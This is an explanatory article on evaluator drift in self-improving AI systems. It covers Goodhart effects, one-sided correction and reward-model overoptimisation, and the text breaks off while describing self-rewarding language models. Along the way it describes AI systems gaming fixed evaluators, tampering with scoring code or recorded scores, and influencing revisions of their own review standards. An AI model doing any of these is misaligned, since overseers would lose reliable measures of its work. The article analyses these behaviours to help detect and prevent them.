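# Evaluator drift in self-improving systems: how review standards can erode when the reviewed system also improves the review

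## What evaluator drift is and how it differs from gaming a fixed test

A self-improving system proposes changes to itself, tests them, and keeps those its evaluator accepts. The evaluator decides whether work is good enough, and can be a person, a test suite, a rubric with a pass mark, or a language model that grades the work (a judge model). Evaluator drift is a change over time in what the evaluator accepts when given the same work. The evaluator can become stricter or more lenient. Erosion is drift that lets more unsound work through.

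Measuring improvement requires an evaluator, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement so that an evaluator always determines what counts as "better". If a system also helps revise its evaluator, its score can rise because the work improved or because the review got easier. The survey's main distinction is therefore between systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator and systems that also modify the criteria of improvement. Nearly all the papers it covers concern the first kind. Still, 318 of them are about evaluators themselves, including co-evolution, in which a system and its evaluator are improved in the same process. Of these, 82% date from 2026, compared with 74% of the whole collection, which favors recent papers by design.

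### The loop

For example, a coding agent might work in a loop on its own harness, which is the code around the model. The harness includes the prompts, tools, memory, and the parts that run, score and record the agent's work.

1. The agent proposes a change, such as a new instruction for how to search a codebase.
2. The loop runs the changed agent on a set of tasks.
3. The evaluator scores the results.
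4. The loop keeps the change if the score is good enough and discards it otherwise.
5. Sometimes a person, or the system itself, revises the evaluator: a new test, a reworded rubric, a different threshold, a newer judge model.
6. The next round starts from whatever survived.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, put a round into symbols. The system's state $S_t$ covers its model parameters together with its memory, skills, tools and workflows. An updater generates candidate changes to that state, a selection step guided by the evaluator $J_t$ picks one of them, $\Delta_t^{\star}$, and the system commits it:

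$$S_{t+1} = F(S_t, \Delta_t^{\star}).$$

The formula does not guarantee that $S_{t+1}$ is better than $S_t$. With a fixed test, $J$ is the same in every round and needs no subscript. Once step 5 happens, the scores from round 3 and round 30 come from different versions of $J$, so a trend line through them may not mean much.

Many existing systems skip step 5. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, note that the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors, which edit their own code and keep the variants that score better, all hold the criterion fixed outside the loop. Their system includes the step. It divides its search into epochs, freezes one evaluator for each epoch, and allows a challenger to replace it only between epochs. They warn that when the code reviewer is replaced, the leading coder's review score may shift even though the coder is unchanged. This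 is a simple case of evaluator drift, but it is deliberate, and they think it is an improvement.

### Three ways a score can rise without better work

**Gaming** happens when the system learns the weak points of an evaluator that has not changed. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a benchmark has $n$ tasks and a timeout of $T$ steps. The measured score counts the tasks a program solves within $T$ steps, and the true score counts the tasks it solves with no time limit. A loop that accepts any change that raises the measured score can accept a series of changes that each lower the true score. As an invented illustration, suppose a program solves two of ten tasks within the timeout and the other eight after it. A revision solves three within the timeout and five after it, and the next revision solves four within the timeout and two after it. The measured score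 rises from 2 to 3 to 4 while the true score falls from 10 to 8 to 6.

No adversary is involved, and no trickery. The losses all lie beyond the timeout, so a rerun with a larger time budget exposes them. (The paper's own name for this is "proxy drift", which invites confusion. The evaluator has not moved; the system has moved away from the goal.)

The weak points of judge models are biases rather than timeouts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, warns that when the same judge is used both to drive updates and to report final results, as is common, the system will probably over-optimise to the judge's hidden biases.

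**Evaluator drift** occurs when the rubric, the threshold or the model behind the judge changes, and the same submission gets a different verdict. Gong and colleagues note that a stricter judge may assign a higher risk to an identical system, while a judge adapted to the system's own outputs may become more permissive. Drift can also occur without an obvious change of standards. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* observes that a judge's reliability depends heavily on its resources, such as the length of text it can take in, the rounds of debate between judges, or the number of tool calls. If researchers do not report these resources, readers cannot tell whether a better result comes from a better agent or a more exhaustive evaluator.

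**Tampering** is when the system directly alters the scoring code or the recorded score. This changes the score without changing the work or the written standard.

Drift, gaming and tampering require different checks. For drift, Gong and colleagues recommend saving earlier versions of the system and rescoring them with different versions of the evaluator under identical test conditions. If the verdicts on the same saved version differ, the evaluator has changed. This check misses gaming, because a gamed evaluator returns the same wrong verdict each time. Detecting gaming requires a better evaluator, with a longer timeout or more expertise. To detect tampering, evaluators need to rerun the scoring somewhere the system cannot reach.

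In practice, gaming and drift can reinforce each other. Gong and colleagues note that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it previously selected, the revision may reinforce its blind spots. The weaknesses that the system exploited then become part of the standard. Freezing the evaluator rules out drift but leaves its weak points in place for the system to find, while revising it can fix those weak points but makes drift possible.

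### Goodhart's law

The general idea behind gaming is older than machine learning and comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. Each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far had the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that July, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1976, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

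*Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's first-person account, describes the law as a humorous throwaway line based on limited empirical observation. The best-known wording is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was writing about examination performance, according to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship. In a Goodhart effect, a measure stops being a good guide once someone uses it as a target. Later theorists have distinguished four kinds of Goodhart effect.

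Strathern's version is too strong if taken literally, because many proxies stay useful under some optimisation pressure. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi's *On the strength of goodhart's law* describes formal work that tries to distinguish cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from cases where it does harm.

Most treatments of the law also assume that the measurer stays fixed. For instance, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a predictor that learns from clean data and then faces people who manipulate its inputs at some cost to themselves. But *Goodhart's law* also includes a remark about the measurers, which bears more closely on the erosion of review standards than the famous sentence does. Authorities that have set a target often have an incentive to show that they met it, so when they notice manipulation, they may let it continue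 in order to claim a "success". Someone who runs a self-improvement loop and wants to report progress is in much the same position, and can also edit the evaluator.

### The two error rates and the pass rate

An evaluator that only passes or fails work can make two kinds of mistake, and two rates describe them. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of sound work that the evaluator accepts. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsound work that it accepts. If $a$ is the share of submitted work that is sound, the pass rate is

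$$p = a \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1 - a) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}.$$

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 submissions, 300 are sound and 700 are unsound. An evaluator with a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 passes 270 of the sound submissions and 70 of the unsound ones, so 21% of the 340 that pass are unsound. That share is about twice the false-positive rate because unsound submissions outnumber sound ones by more than two to one. A loop that keeps whatever passes then builds its next round partly on unsound work.

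### Why evaluators have to change

Freezing the evaluator, the simple response to the danger of drift, does not work for long, for three reasons.

A test can reject a correct solution because it expects one particular format, or accept a broken one because nobody thought of the input that breaks it. Chen and colleagues rank tests and compilers as reliable but incomplete evaluators, because a program can pass its tests and still be incorrect. A bad question in a one-off exam changes the score by only a few points, but in a self-improvement loop it selects for the wrong thing every round. Leaving a known error in place is therefore also a choice about what standard to apply.

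The work being judged also changes. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a system that trains three models together: a Challenger that sets tasks, a Solver that answers them, and a Judge that scores the answers. It compares this system with a variant whose Judge stays frozen. According to the paper, the two diverge when the Solver reaches the frozen Judge's ceiling and the Judge's rewards stop separating good responses from bad ones. The score stops being informative even though the Judge has not drifted. Gong and colleagues make the related point that safety tests may lose coverage as new kinds of failure emerge.

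People often do not know what they want until they have seen some examples. The best-known evidence comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), in which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term *criteria drift*. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria, asks the user to mark sample outputs good or bad, and selects automated checks that agree with those marks. Nine industry practitioners used it to evaluate how a language model extracted named entities from 100 tweets.

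Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new types of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, had a rule that extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output that broke it even once. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely settle the criteria before looking at outputs, because people need criteria to grade outputs but find out what their criteria are by grading.

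This was a small qualitative study with sessions of about an hour, and it did not involve a self-improving system. It shows that criteria drift happens to competent people acting in good faith, but not how often it happens or how far it goes. It also shows a drawback of rigid consistency, since one participant twice failed an output that they did not think was bad, just to match their own earlier grades.

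EvalGen reports *coverage*, the share of bad outputs that the checks fail (1 − FPR), and the *false failure rate*, the share of good outputs that they fail (1 − TPR). When participants in the study inspected the checks on outputs they had not graded, only one checked the table in a way that tested coverage. The rest looked at the outputs that a check had failed and asked whether the failure was fair. This habit catches an evaluator that is too strict but does very little to catch one that is too lenient, because the bad outputs it missed are among the passes, which few people inspect.

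### Justified revision and erosion

A revision to the evaluator is justified when it corrects mistakes, so that the evaluator passes sound work it used to reject or fails unsound work it used to accept. The reason for the revision should also hold regardless of how the revision affects the current system's score. For example, it is a good reason that a test requires a file name the task never specified. A drop in the pass rate to almost zero is not enough, although it may be a good prompt to look for such a reason.

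A repair raises the TPR or lowers the FPR without making the other worse, while erosion raises the FPR. Many real revisions mix the two. For instance, lowering a threshold usually admits more sound work and more unsound work, which is still erosion by the definition above. It may be worth accepting where rejecting good work does serious harm, provided that someone weighs the added sound work against the added unsound work and doesn't just notice that the pass rate went up.

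Whether changing the proper-noun rule from "all" to "most" is erosion or repair depends on the purpose of the list, and can't be determined from the outputs alone. If the list must contain only proper nouns, the change is erosion, but if the user can tolerate an occasional other word, the old rule was rejecting good outputs and the change fixes it. Shankar and colleagues describe the participants as reinterpreting criteria to better fit the model's behaviour. On that description alone, the change looks more like erosion, because the standard was adjusted to match what the model was already producing.

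The pass rate is no help in telling these cases apart. The table continues the invented case of 1,000 submissions.

| What happened | Sound submissions | TPR | FPR | Passed | Unsound among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 340 | 70 (21%) |
| The work improved | 330 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 364 | 67 (18%) |
| A revision stopped most wrongful rejections | 300 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 364 | 70 (19%) |
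| More unsound work got through | 300 | 0.90 | 0.134 | 364 | 94 (26%) |
| The work got worse and more unsound work got through | 250 | 0.90 | 0.153 | 340 | 115 (34%) |

Real progress, a justified revision, and a decline in how reliably a pass indicates sound work can all end at 364 passes. The last row may be the most worrying, because the pass rate stays the same while the share of unsound work among the passes rises from about a fifth to about a third. The formula is one equation with three unknowns, so the pass rate alone cannot show which of them changed.

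Even the fourth row has two possible causes. The FPR can rise through erosion, where the evaluator becomes more lenient, or through gaming, where the system learns to produce the kind of unsound work that an unchanged evaluator accepts. Rescoring old submissions distinguishes the two, because only erosion changes their verdicts.

Rescoring shows that an evaluator moved, but to learn whether it moved for the better somebody has to know which submissions were sound. That takes an anchor set, a fixed set of items with trusted labels on which each version of the evaluator gets a score. The anchor set supplies the TPR and the FPR, and the share of sound work then follows from the pass rate:

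$$a = \frac{p - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For the second row of the table this gives (0.364 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.33, as it should. The calculation assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes on new work at the same rates as on the anchor set. Gaming breaks that assumption. If the system has found a kind of unsound work that the anchor set does not contain, the measured FPR stays at 0.10, and the formula counts the extra passes as better work.

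## What theory predicts when the reviewed system helps revise the review

A loop that revises its evaluator chooses among possible evaluators, much as it chooses among versions of the system. It needs some criterion for that choice, such as agreement with past verdicts, the number of complaints, or how fast the system's score rises. Each of these is only a proxy for how well an evaluator tells sound work from unsound work, so Goodhart's law applies to the choice of evaluator as well as to the choice of system.

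### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal $G$ but can act only on a proxy $M$, and keeps the options that score above a threshold on $M$. This model can describe evaluator drift if the regulator is choosing an evaluator. $G$ is then how well a candidate evaluator separates sound from unsound work, and $M$ is whatever the loop uses to compare candidates.

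Regressional effects come from noise. If $M = G + \xi$, where $\xi$ is random error, then selecting for high $M$ selects for both high $G$ and high $\xi$. Suppose a team compares 20 judge models on an anchor set of 100 items, and each model's true accuracy is 80%. The best of them will typically score about 87% by chance. The team installs that model and thinks it has gained seven points of accuracy, but the model's true accuracy is still 80%.

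*Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post by Garrabrant that the paper builds on, calls this effect the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid. The remedy is a second proxy with independent errors, which here means using one anchor set to choose the judge and another to measure it. Regressional effects alone do not make evaluators more lenient, because noise has no consistent direction.

The harm from noise depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum, $M = G + \xi$, and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, $M$ and $G$ are negatively correlated among the top values of $M$, so selecting harder gives worse results. The first case resembles a judge that is slightly wrong about everything, while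 the second resembles one that is nearly always right but gives an enormous score to some rare kind of nonsense. A revision that fixes many small errors but introduces one such rare error could look like progress for a long time.

An extremal effect occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. Among ordinary judge models, agreement with past verdicts is a fair guide to how well a model tells sound items from flawed ones. But suppose 95% of the past items were sound. A judge that passes everything agrees with 95% of the labels, while a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 agrees with only 90%. A strong enough search for agreement will find the judge that passes everything.

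*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, likens regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. In the invented example, the problem is easy to fix because reporting the two error rates separately immediately reveals the lenient judge.

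Causal effects arise when the regulator acts on the proxy and breaks its link with the goal. This can happen even if nobody misunderstands anything. Under a fixed evaluator, the pass rate usually goes up when the work gets better. Lowering the threshold also raises the pass rate, but it doesn't improve the work. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing the grades.

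*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a test for causal Goodhart effects, which disappear if one only selects cases with high proxy values and does nothing to produce those values. Comparing ten versions of a system under one frozen evaluator is only selection, while editing the evaluator between versions is an intervention. Garrabrant wrote in the post that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, but a loop that edits its own evaluator seems to be one.

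A learned judge can also reward a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, even if nobody changes a threshold. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, the judge may learn to reward length, and the system then produces longer answers that are no better. If the loop retrains the judge on the answers it accepted, those long answers become its examples of good work.

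Adversarial effects occur when another agent with its own goals responds to the regulator's choice of proxy. The standard example, possibly apocryphal, is that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Such an agent can only look for weak points in a fixed evaluator, but if the evaluator can be revised, the agent can also try to influence the revision.

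### Agents that can influence their own standard

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) studies this problem formally, using an agent that acts while it is still learning what counts as a reward. The learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it depends only on background facts about the environment. It is *unriggable*, a weaker condition, if (roughly) the agent's actions cannot shift the expected result of the learning. If the process is riggable, the agent may accept a guaranteed loss under every possible reward function to steer the learning in its favor. The paper concludes that a learning process people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable. A loop in which developers revise the rubric after reading the system's output fits that description.

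Not every system has goals or the skill to pursue them in this way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that adversarial effects were not expected in its 2022 experiments because the models were too weak, but warns that this could change. Selection can produce much the same result without intent. Suppose a loop keeps a revised evaluator whenever the system scores higher under the new version than under the old one. The loop will then favor more lenient evaluators, up to one that accepts everything, and treat each step in that direction as an improvement.

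*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by contrast, proves that an agent will not change its utility function if it judges the proposed change by its present utility function and requires a strict gain. A self-improving system could apply the same rule by letting the old evaluator, rather than the new one, decide whether to accept the replacement. This would prevent the slide toward leniency, but it would also preserve the old evaluator's mistakes. An evaluator can't detect its mistakes by its own standard, so evidence of them has to come from elsewhere, such as trusted labels or how the accepted work later turns out.

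Changing a standard also carries risks that changing behaviour does not. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models agents that rewrite their policy and agents that rewrite their utility function. The consequences are mostly similar, but some pitfalls occur only when an agent can rewrite its utility function.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category in the fourfold division is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional category doesn't feel like what the original law was about. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* regards regressional and extremal effects as mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid. For evaluator drift, the division is most useful for choosing a remedy. For example, a fresh anchor set corrects an overestimate caused by noise, but doesn't stop a developer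 from lowering the threshold to hit a target.

### One-sided correction

Goodhart effects explain why a revised evaluator may be worse than it looks, but most of them do not explain why its errors should lean toward leniency. One-sided correction explains the leniency. A wrongful rejection often leads to a complaint, or at least a failed run with a log that somebody reads, while wrongly accepted work goes into the next version unnoticed. A reviser who sees only wrongful rejections will keep fixing those, which makes the evaluator more lenient.

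Take the invented batch of 1,000 submissions again, with 300 sound and 700 unsound, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. The evaluator rejects 660 submissions, of which 30 are sound. Somebody studies those 30, finds a rule that many of them broke for no good reason, and relaxes it. The relaxed rule admits half of the 30. It also admits a tenth of the 630 rejected submissions that are unsound, because some of them had failed under the same rule. If every revision works like this, then

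$$\mathrm{TPR}_{n+1} = \mathrm{TPR}_n + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TPR}_n), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_{n+1} = \mathrm{FPR}_n + \tfrac{1}{10}(1 - \mathrm{FPR}_n).$$

| Revisions so far | TPR | FPR | Sound accepted | Unsound accepted | Unsound share of accepted work | Unsound admitted per sound one, latest revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 270 | 70 | 21% | – |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 285 | 133 | 32% | 4.2 |
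| 2 | 0.975 | 0.27 | 293 | 190 | 39% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 296 | 241 | 45% | 13.6 |

To the reviser, this looks like steady success, because the number of wrongly rejected submissions falls from 30 to about 4, as intended. Meanwhile, the number of unsound submissions that pass rises from 70 to 241. Each revision also admits more unsound submissions for every sound one it recovers, because it admits half of the sound work still being rejected, which is a small and shrinking pool, and a tenth of the much larger pool of rejected unsound work. Under the equations, the FPR keeps rising toward 1, where the evaluator accepts everything and 70% of accepted work is unsound.

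The example assumes that each revision admits the same fractions, the mix of submissions stays the same, nobody takes back a pass, and nobody counts the unsound work that a revision lets in. Changing each one has a quite different effect.

- **More precise revisions.** If each revision admits sound work only, the FPR stays at 0.10. After three revisions 366 submissions pass and 19% of them are unsound, which is better than at the start. If each revision admits 1% of the rejected unsound work instead of 10%, the FPR reaches only 0.13.
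- **Correction in both directions.** Suppose each revision also catches a share $d$ of the unsound work that was passing, and harms no sound work in doing so. The FPR then settles at $0.1/(0.1 + d)$. With $d = 0.1$ that is 0.50, and with $d = 0.5$ it is about 0.17. Holding the FPR at 0.10 takes $d = 0.9$, because the first revision lets in 63 unsound submissions and only 70 were passing before it.
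- **Counting both sides first.** The first revision would gain 15 sound submissions at the cost of 63 unsound ones. A reviser who knew this would probably look for a narrower fix, and the slide would end before it began.
- **Better submissions.** If the sound share of submissions rose from 30% to about 57% over the three revisions, unsound work would still make up 21% of what passes, even with an FPR of 0.34. This offsets the erosion without stopping it, and it could hide the erosion from anyone who watches only the quality of accepted work.

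Putting equal effort into avoiding wrong acceptances and wrong rejections is not enough when most submissions are unsound and the evaluator already rejects most of those. Even a slightly looser standard then gives a very large pool of unsound submissions a chance of being accepted.

### Does one-sided correction happen? The dispute over patents

The most developed theory of one-sided correction concerns American patents. Masur (2011), in *Patent Inflation*, starts from the fact that applicants can appeal a patent denial to a specialised court, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, but nobody can appeal a grant. The Patent and Trademark Office dislikes appeals and reversals, so it grants anything the court might plausibly allow. The denials that reach the court are then mostly for inventions beyond what current law allows to be patented.

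The standard can loosen even though most of these appeals fail. Masur puts the court's reversal rate at about 15% since its creation in 1982. Only successful appeals change the law, and each one sets a precedent that moves the boundary outward. The office then loosens its standard to keep its margin of safety, and the next appeals come from further out.

Masur's model depends on disagreement among judges, since otherwise no applicant could draw an unusually friendly panel. It also has a limit on expansion that the invented batch lacks. The court normally sits in panels of three, so the most permissive judge needs one other judge's vote. If precedents do not change the judges' own views, expansion stops once the law reaches the position of the second most permissive judge, except where the court makes an error. A court that always sat as a whole would stay near its median judge. For a loop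 that uses several judge models, this suggests that how it combines their votes matters as much as their average strictness.

In *What Are the Sources of Patent Inflation?*, Ouellette (2011) tested the theory against 324 of the court's patentability rulings from 1990, 2000 and 2008 to 2010. Only 25 reversed or vacated a rejection by the patent office, even on a generous count. She found none of the 25 doctrinally significant, and later cases were less likely to cite them. She accepts that the office leans toward granting patents, but thinks the law loosened for other reasons, including the presumption in infringement suits that a granted patent is valid.

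Masur's reply, *Inflation Indicators*, argues that his theory predicts a small number of reversals. He also notes that, by Ouellette's count, reversals make up about 13% of the significant cases in a leading casebook, compared with 7.7% of her sample. He thinks the proper test would compare doctrines that reach the court through denied applications with doctrines that arise only in infringement suits, because his theory predicts inflation only in the first group. Ouellette did not run that comparison, and the casebook figure rests on ten cases.

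Both sides of the dispute agree that appeals are lopsided and that patent law has loosened, but they disagree about whether the lopsided appeals caused the loosening. The invented batch likewise doesn't establish what happens in practice. It shows that a series of reasonable revisions can more than triple the FPR, but the result depends heavily on how much unsound work each revision lets in. Theory doesn't predict that amount, or how often real revisers neglect accepted work, though most participants in the EvalGen study neglected it when they inspected their checks on ungraded outputs.

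### A guarantee for one update does not cover a chain

*The Self-Improvement Problem* studies what an automatic gate can guarantee when it decides whether to accept a change to a program. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them. The paper proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both, if programs may run forever and may refer to the gate. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then fails its task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong.

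Practical loops avoid this result by limiting each program to at most $T$ steps and considering a finite number of proposals. A program that tries to run the whole gate inside itself then times out. Under these limits, exhaustive testing accepts only changes that raise the time-limited score, and it always finds an improvement if the proposals contain one.

This guarantee covers a single update, and the paper shows that it does not carry over to a chain. Take $2k$ tasks, numbered from 0, and a series of programs $p_0, p_1, \ldots, p_k$. Program $p_i$ treats the tasks as follows:

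- It solves the first $i$ tasks immediately.
- It fails the last $i$ tasks.
- It solves all the tasks in between, but only after idling for $T + 1$ steps, which is too late to count.

Each update turns one slow success into a fast one and another slow success into a failure, so $p_i$ has a time-limited score of $i$ and a true score of $2k - i$. Every update raises the time-limited score, so the gate is correct by its own measure to accept it. Over $k$ updates, the time-limited score rises from 0 to $k$ while the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$.

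As in the earlier example of ten tasks with a timeout, the evaluator never changes, so this is proxy drift rather than evaluator drift. A larger time budget reveals the loss. The paper recommends a fixed budget in each round for speed, with an occasional re-evaluation under a larger one. It leaves open how fast the loss can grow if the system adapts to the re-evaluation schedule. If anything, this theorem supports revising the evaluator, since lengthening the timeout is a revision.

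It applies to evaluator drift by analogy. Suppose a loop accepts a new evaluator whenever its false positive rate is no more than two percentage points above its predecessor's. Each replacement looks harmless, but twelve of them can raise the rate from 0.10 to 0.34, the same level the three careless revisions reached. Comparing each new evaluator with the first one instead of the latest prevents this particular form of drift.

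The paper also helps explain why there is pressure to loosen the standard. A gate that accepts every update is complete, and one that rejects every update is sound. A more useful sound gate accepts only updates that come with a checked proof of improvement, but in the unrestricted setting it misses infinitely many real improvements. A strict evaluator may therefore keep rejecting real improvements, which gives people apparently good reasons to relax it.

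These are worst-case theorems about automatic gates and do not apply to a gate that consults a person. They do not imply that self-improvement is impossible or that any particular system is broken, as the paper stresses.

### When work arrives faster than anyone can check it

A review process can drift even if nobody edits the rubric. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model a scientific venue whose reviewers properly check a submission with probability $q$ and otherwise judge by appearances. Checked work gets a score equal to its true value $T$. Unchecked work gets $T + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is an error that averages zero. The model blends the two cases into a single score, $S = T + (1 - q)\Delta$, and the correlation between score and truth is then

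$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1 - q)^2\, r}}, \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The chance $q$ that a claim gets a decisive check depends on the workload. If decisive checks of all incoming claims would take $\Lambda$ times the available capacity, then $q$ is 1 for $\Lambda \le 1$ and $1/\Lambda$ above that. With $r = 4$, for example, the correlation is 1 when reviewers can keep up, 0.71 when the workload is twice their capacity, and 0.49 when it is ten times their capacity. A self-improving system raises $\Lambda$ if it produces more changes each month for the same few reviewers, so a submission that would once have failed a check may now pass because it looks fine.

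The model also includes an author who divides effort between real quality, with return $f(e)$ for a share $e$ of effort, and looking good, which yields returns at the rate $(1 - q)\gamma$. If $(1 - q)\gamma \ge f'(0)$, the author does best by putting no effort into quality. This condition does not depend on the noise ratio $r$, so scores may still track the truth well after the incentive to produce sound work has gone. A good track record is therefore weak evidence that the review will stay reliable.

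You et al. call this collapse mathematically inevitable, but only if checking capacity stays fixed while the volume of claims and the ease of imitation grow exponentially, so their conclusion is a forecast rather than a theorem. Their inequality reverses if capacity grows fast enough, which is why they want AI tools to check claims rather than predict scores.

### What would make a revising loop tighten its standards

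One-sided correction can make an evaluator too strict or too lenient, depending on which mistakes the reviser hears about. Suppose the reviser hears only about unsound work that was accepted, and each revision makes the evaluator reject half of the unsound work it had been accepting, along with a tenth of the sound work. After three revisions the FPR falls from 0.10 to about 0.01 and the TPR from 0.90 to 0.66. Only 4% of accepted work is now unsound, but the evaluator rejects 103 of the 300 sound submissions, so the revisions have not repaired it any more than they did in the lenient case.

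In a self-improving loop, how much review standards erode depends partly on what happens to rejected work. If the loop deletes a rejected variant, that variant cannot prompt an appeal. But if the system studies its own failures and can also edit the tests, every failure will give it a reason to relax them. Erosion also depends on whether flaws in accepted work are noticed. An unsound code change that crashes the next run is easy to notice, and the natural response is to add a test. A plausible but wrong research claim, or a safety review that overlooked something, may never cause a visible failure. Theory would therefore predict more erosion in areas where flaws in accepted work tend to go unnoticed.

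The patent dispute includes two cases of outside pressure toward stricter standards. The National Institutes of Health pressed the patent office over its utility requirement, and the office raised it. Information technology companies complained for years about poor patents, and the office announced that it would reject claims with two or more plausible readings. *Inflation Indicators* accepts both cases as consistent with the theory, since the office cares about its reputation with more than one audience, but doubts that the office applied the rule on plausible readings much. In both cases, outsiders who objected to the patents being granted made the complaints that the appeals process leaves out.

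A loop can include a similar counterweight by sampling accepted work as well as rejected work, and by giving whoever examines the sample a reason to find mistakes. In the invented batch, about one accepted submission in five is unsound at the start, so a random sample of 50 accepted submissions should contain about ten unsound ones. If only one accepted submission in a hundred is unsound, a sample of the same size would contain none about 60% of the time. Evidence for tightening therefore takes more work to find as the evaluator improves, while any remaining wrongful rejections can still produce complaints.

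## Experiments in which a model is trained on its own verdicts

Theory does not settle how much unsound work a changing evaluator accepts. In the simplest experiment that can measure this, one language model writes answers, grades them, and trains on its own grades. Because the same weights produce the answers and the grades, each round of training changes both the system and its evaluator.

### Over-optimising a fixed reward model

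These experiments build on earlier work with judges that do not change. A reward model is a judge model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Human labels are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The experiment trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

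The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and the original, which measures how far optimisation has moved the system's outputs. In best-of-$n$ selection, the system writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score then follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

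which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gives a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also gave better gold scores. The best-of-$n$ formula came from runs with $n$ up to 1,000 and correctly predicted a later run with $n$ up to 60,000.

The paper attributes the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal effects, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. Normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because the gold score would then keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy score.

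It also estimates the benefit of replacing the proxy during training. If developers train a fresh reward model $k$ times on new gold labels, the formula predicts a final score higher by $\beta d \log k$. This favors revising the evaluator, but it is a projection that assumes every fresh model has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It also depends on a source of gold labels, which a model that trains on its own verdicts lacks.

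*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Past $K \approx \log M$, further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. Doubling the achievable gain takes about $M^4$ comparisons instead of $M$.

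Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found a good fit, although a plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well for their smallest proxy. If the result carries over to self-training, self-training should eventually go wrong. Each round moves the system further from its starting point, so $K$ grows, but the model's own verdicts add no outside information, so $M$ does not grow.

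### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained the judge along with the system because they saw a frozen reward model as a bottleneck. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five. The researchers then trained it to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest-graded one.

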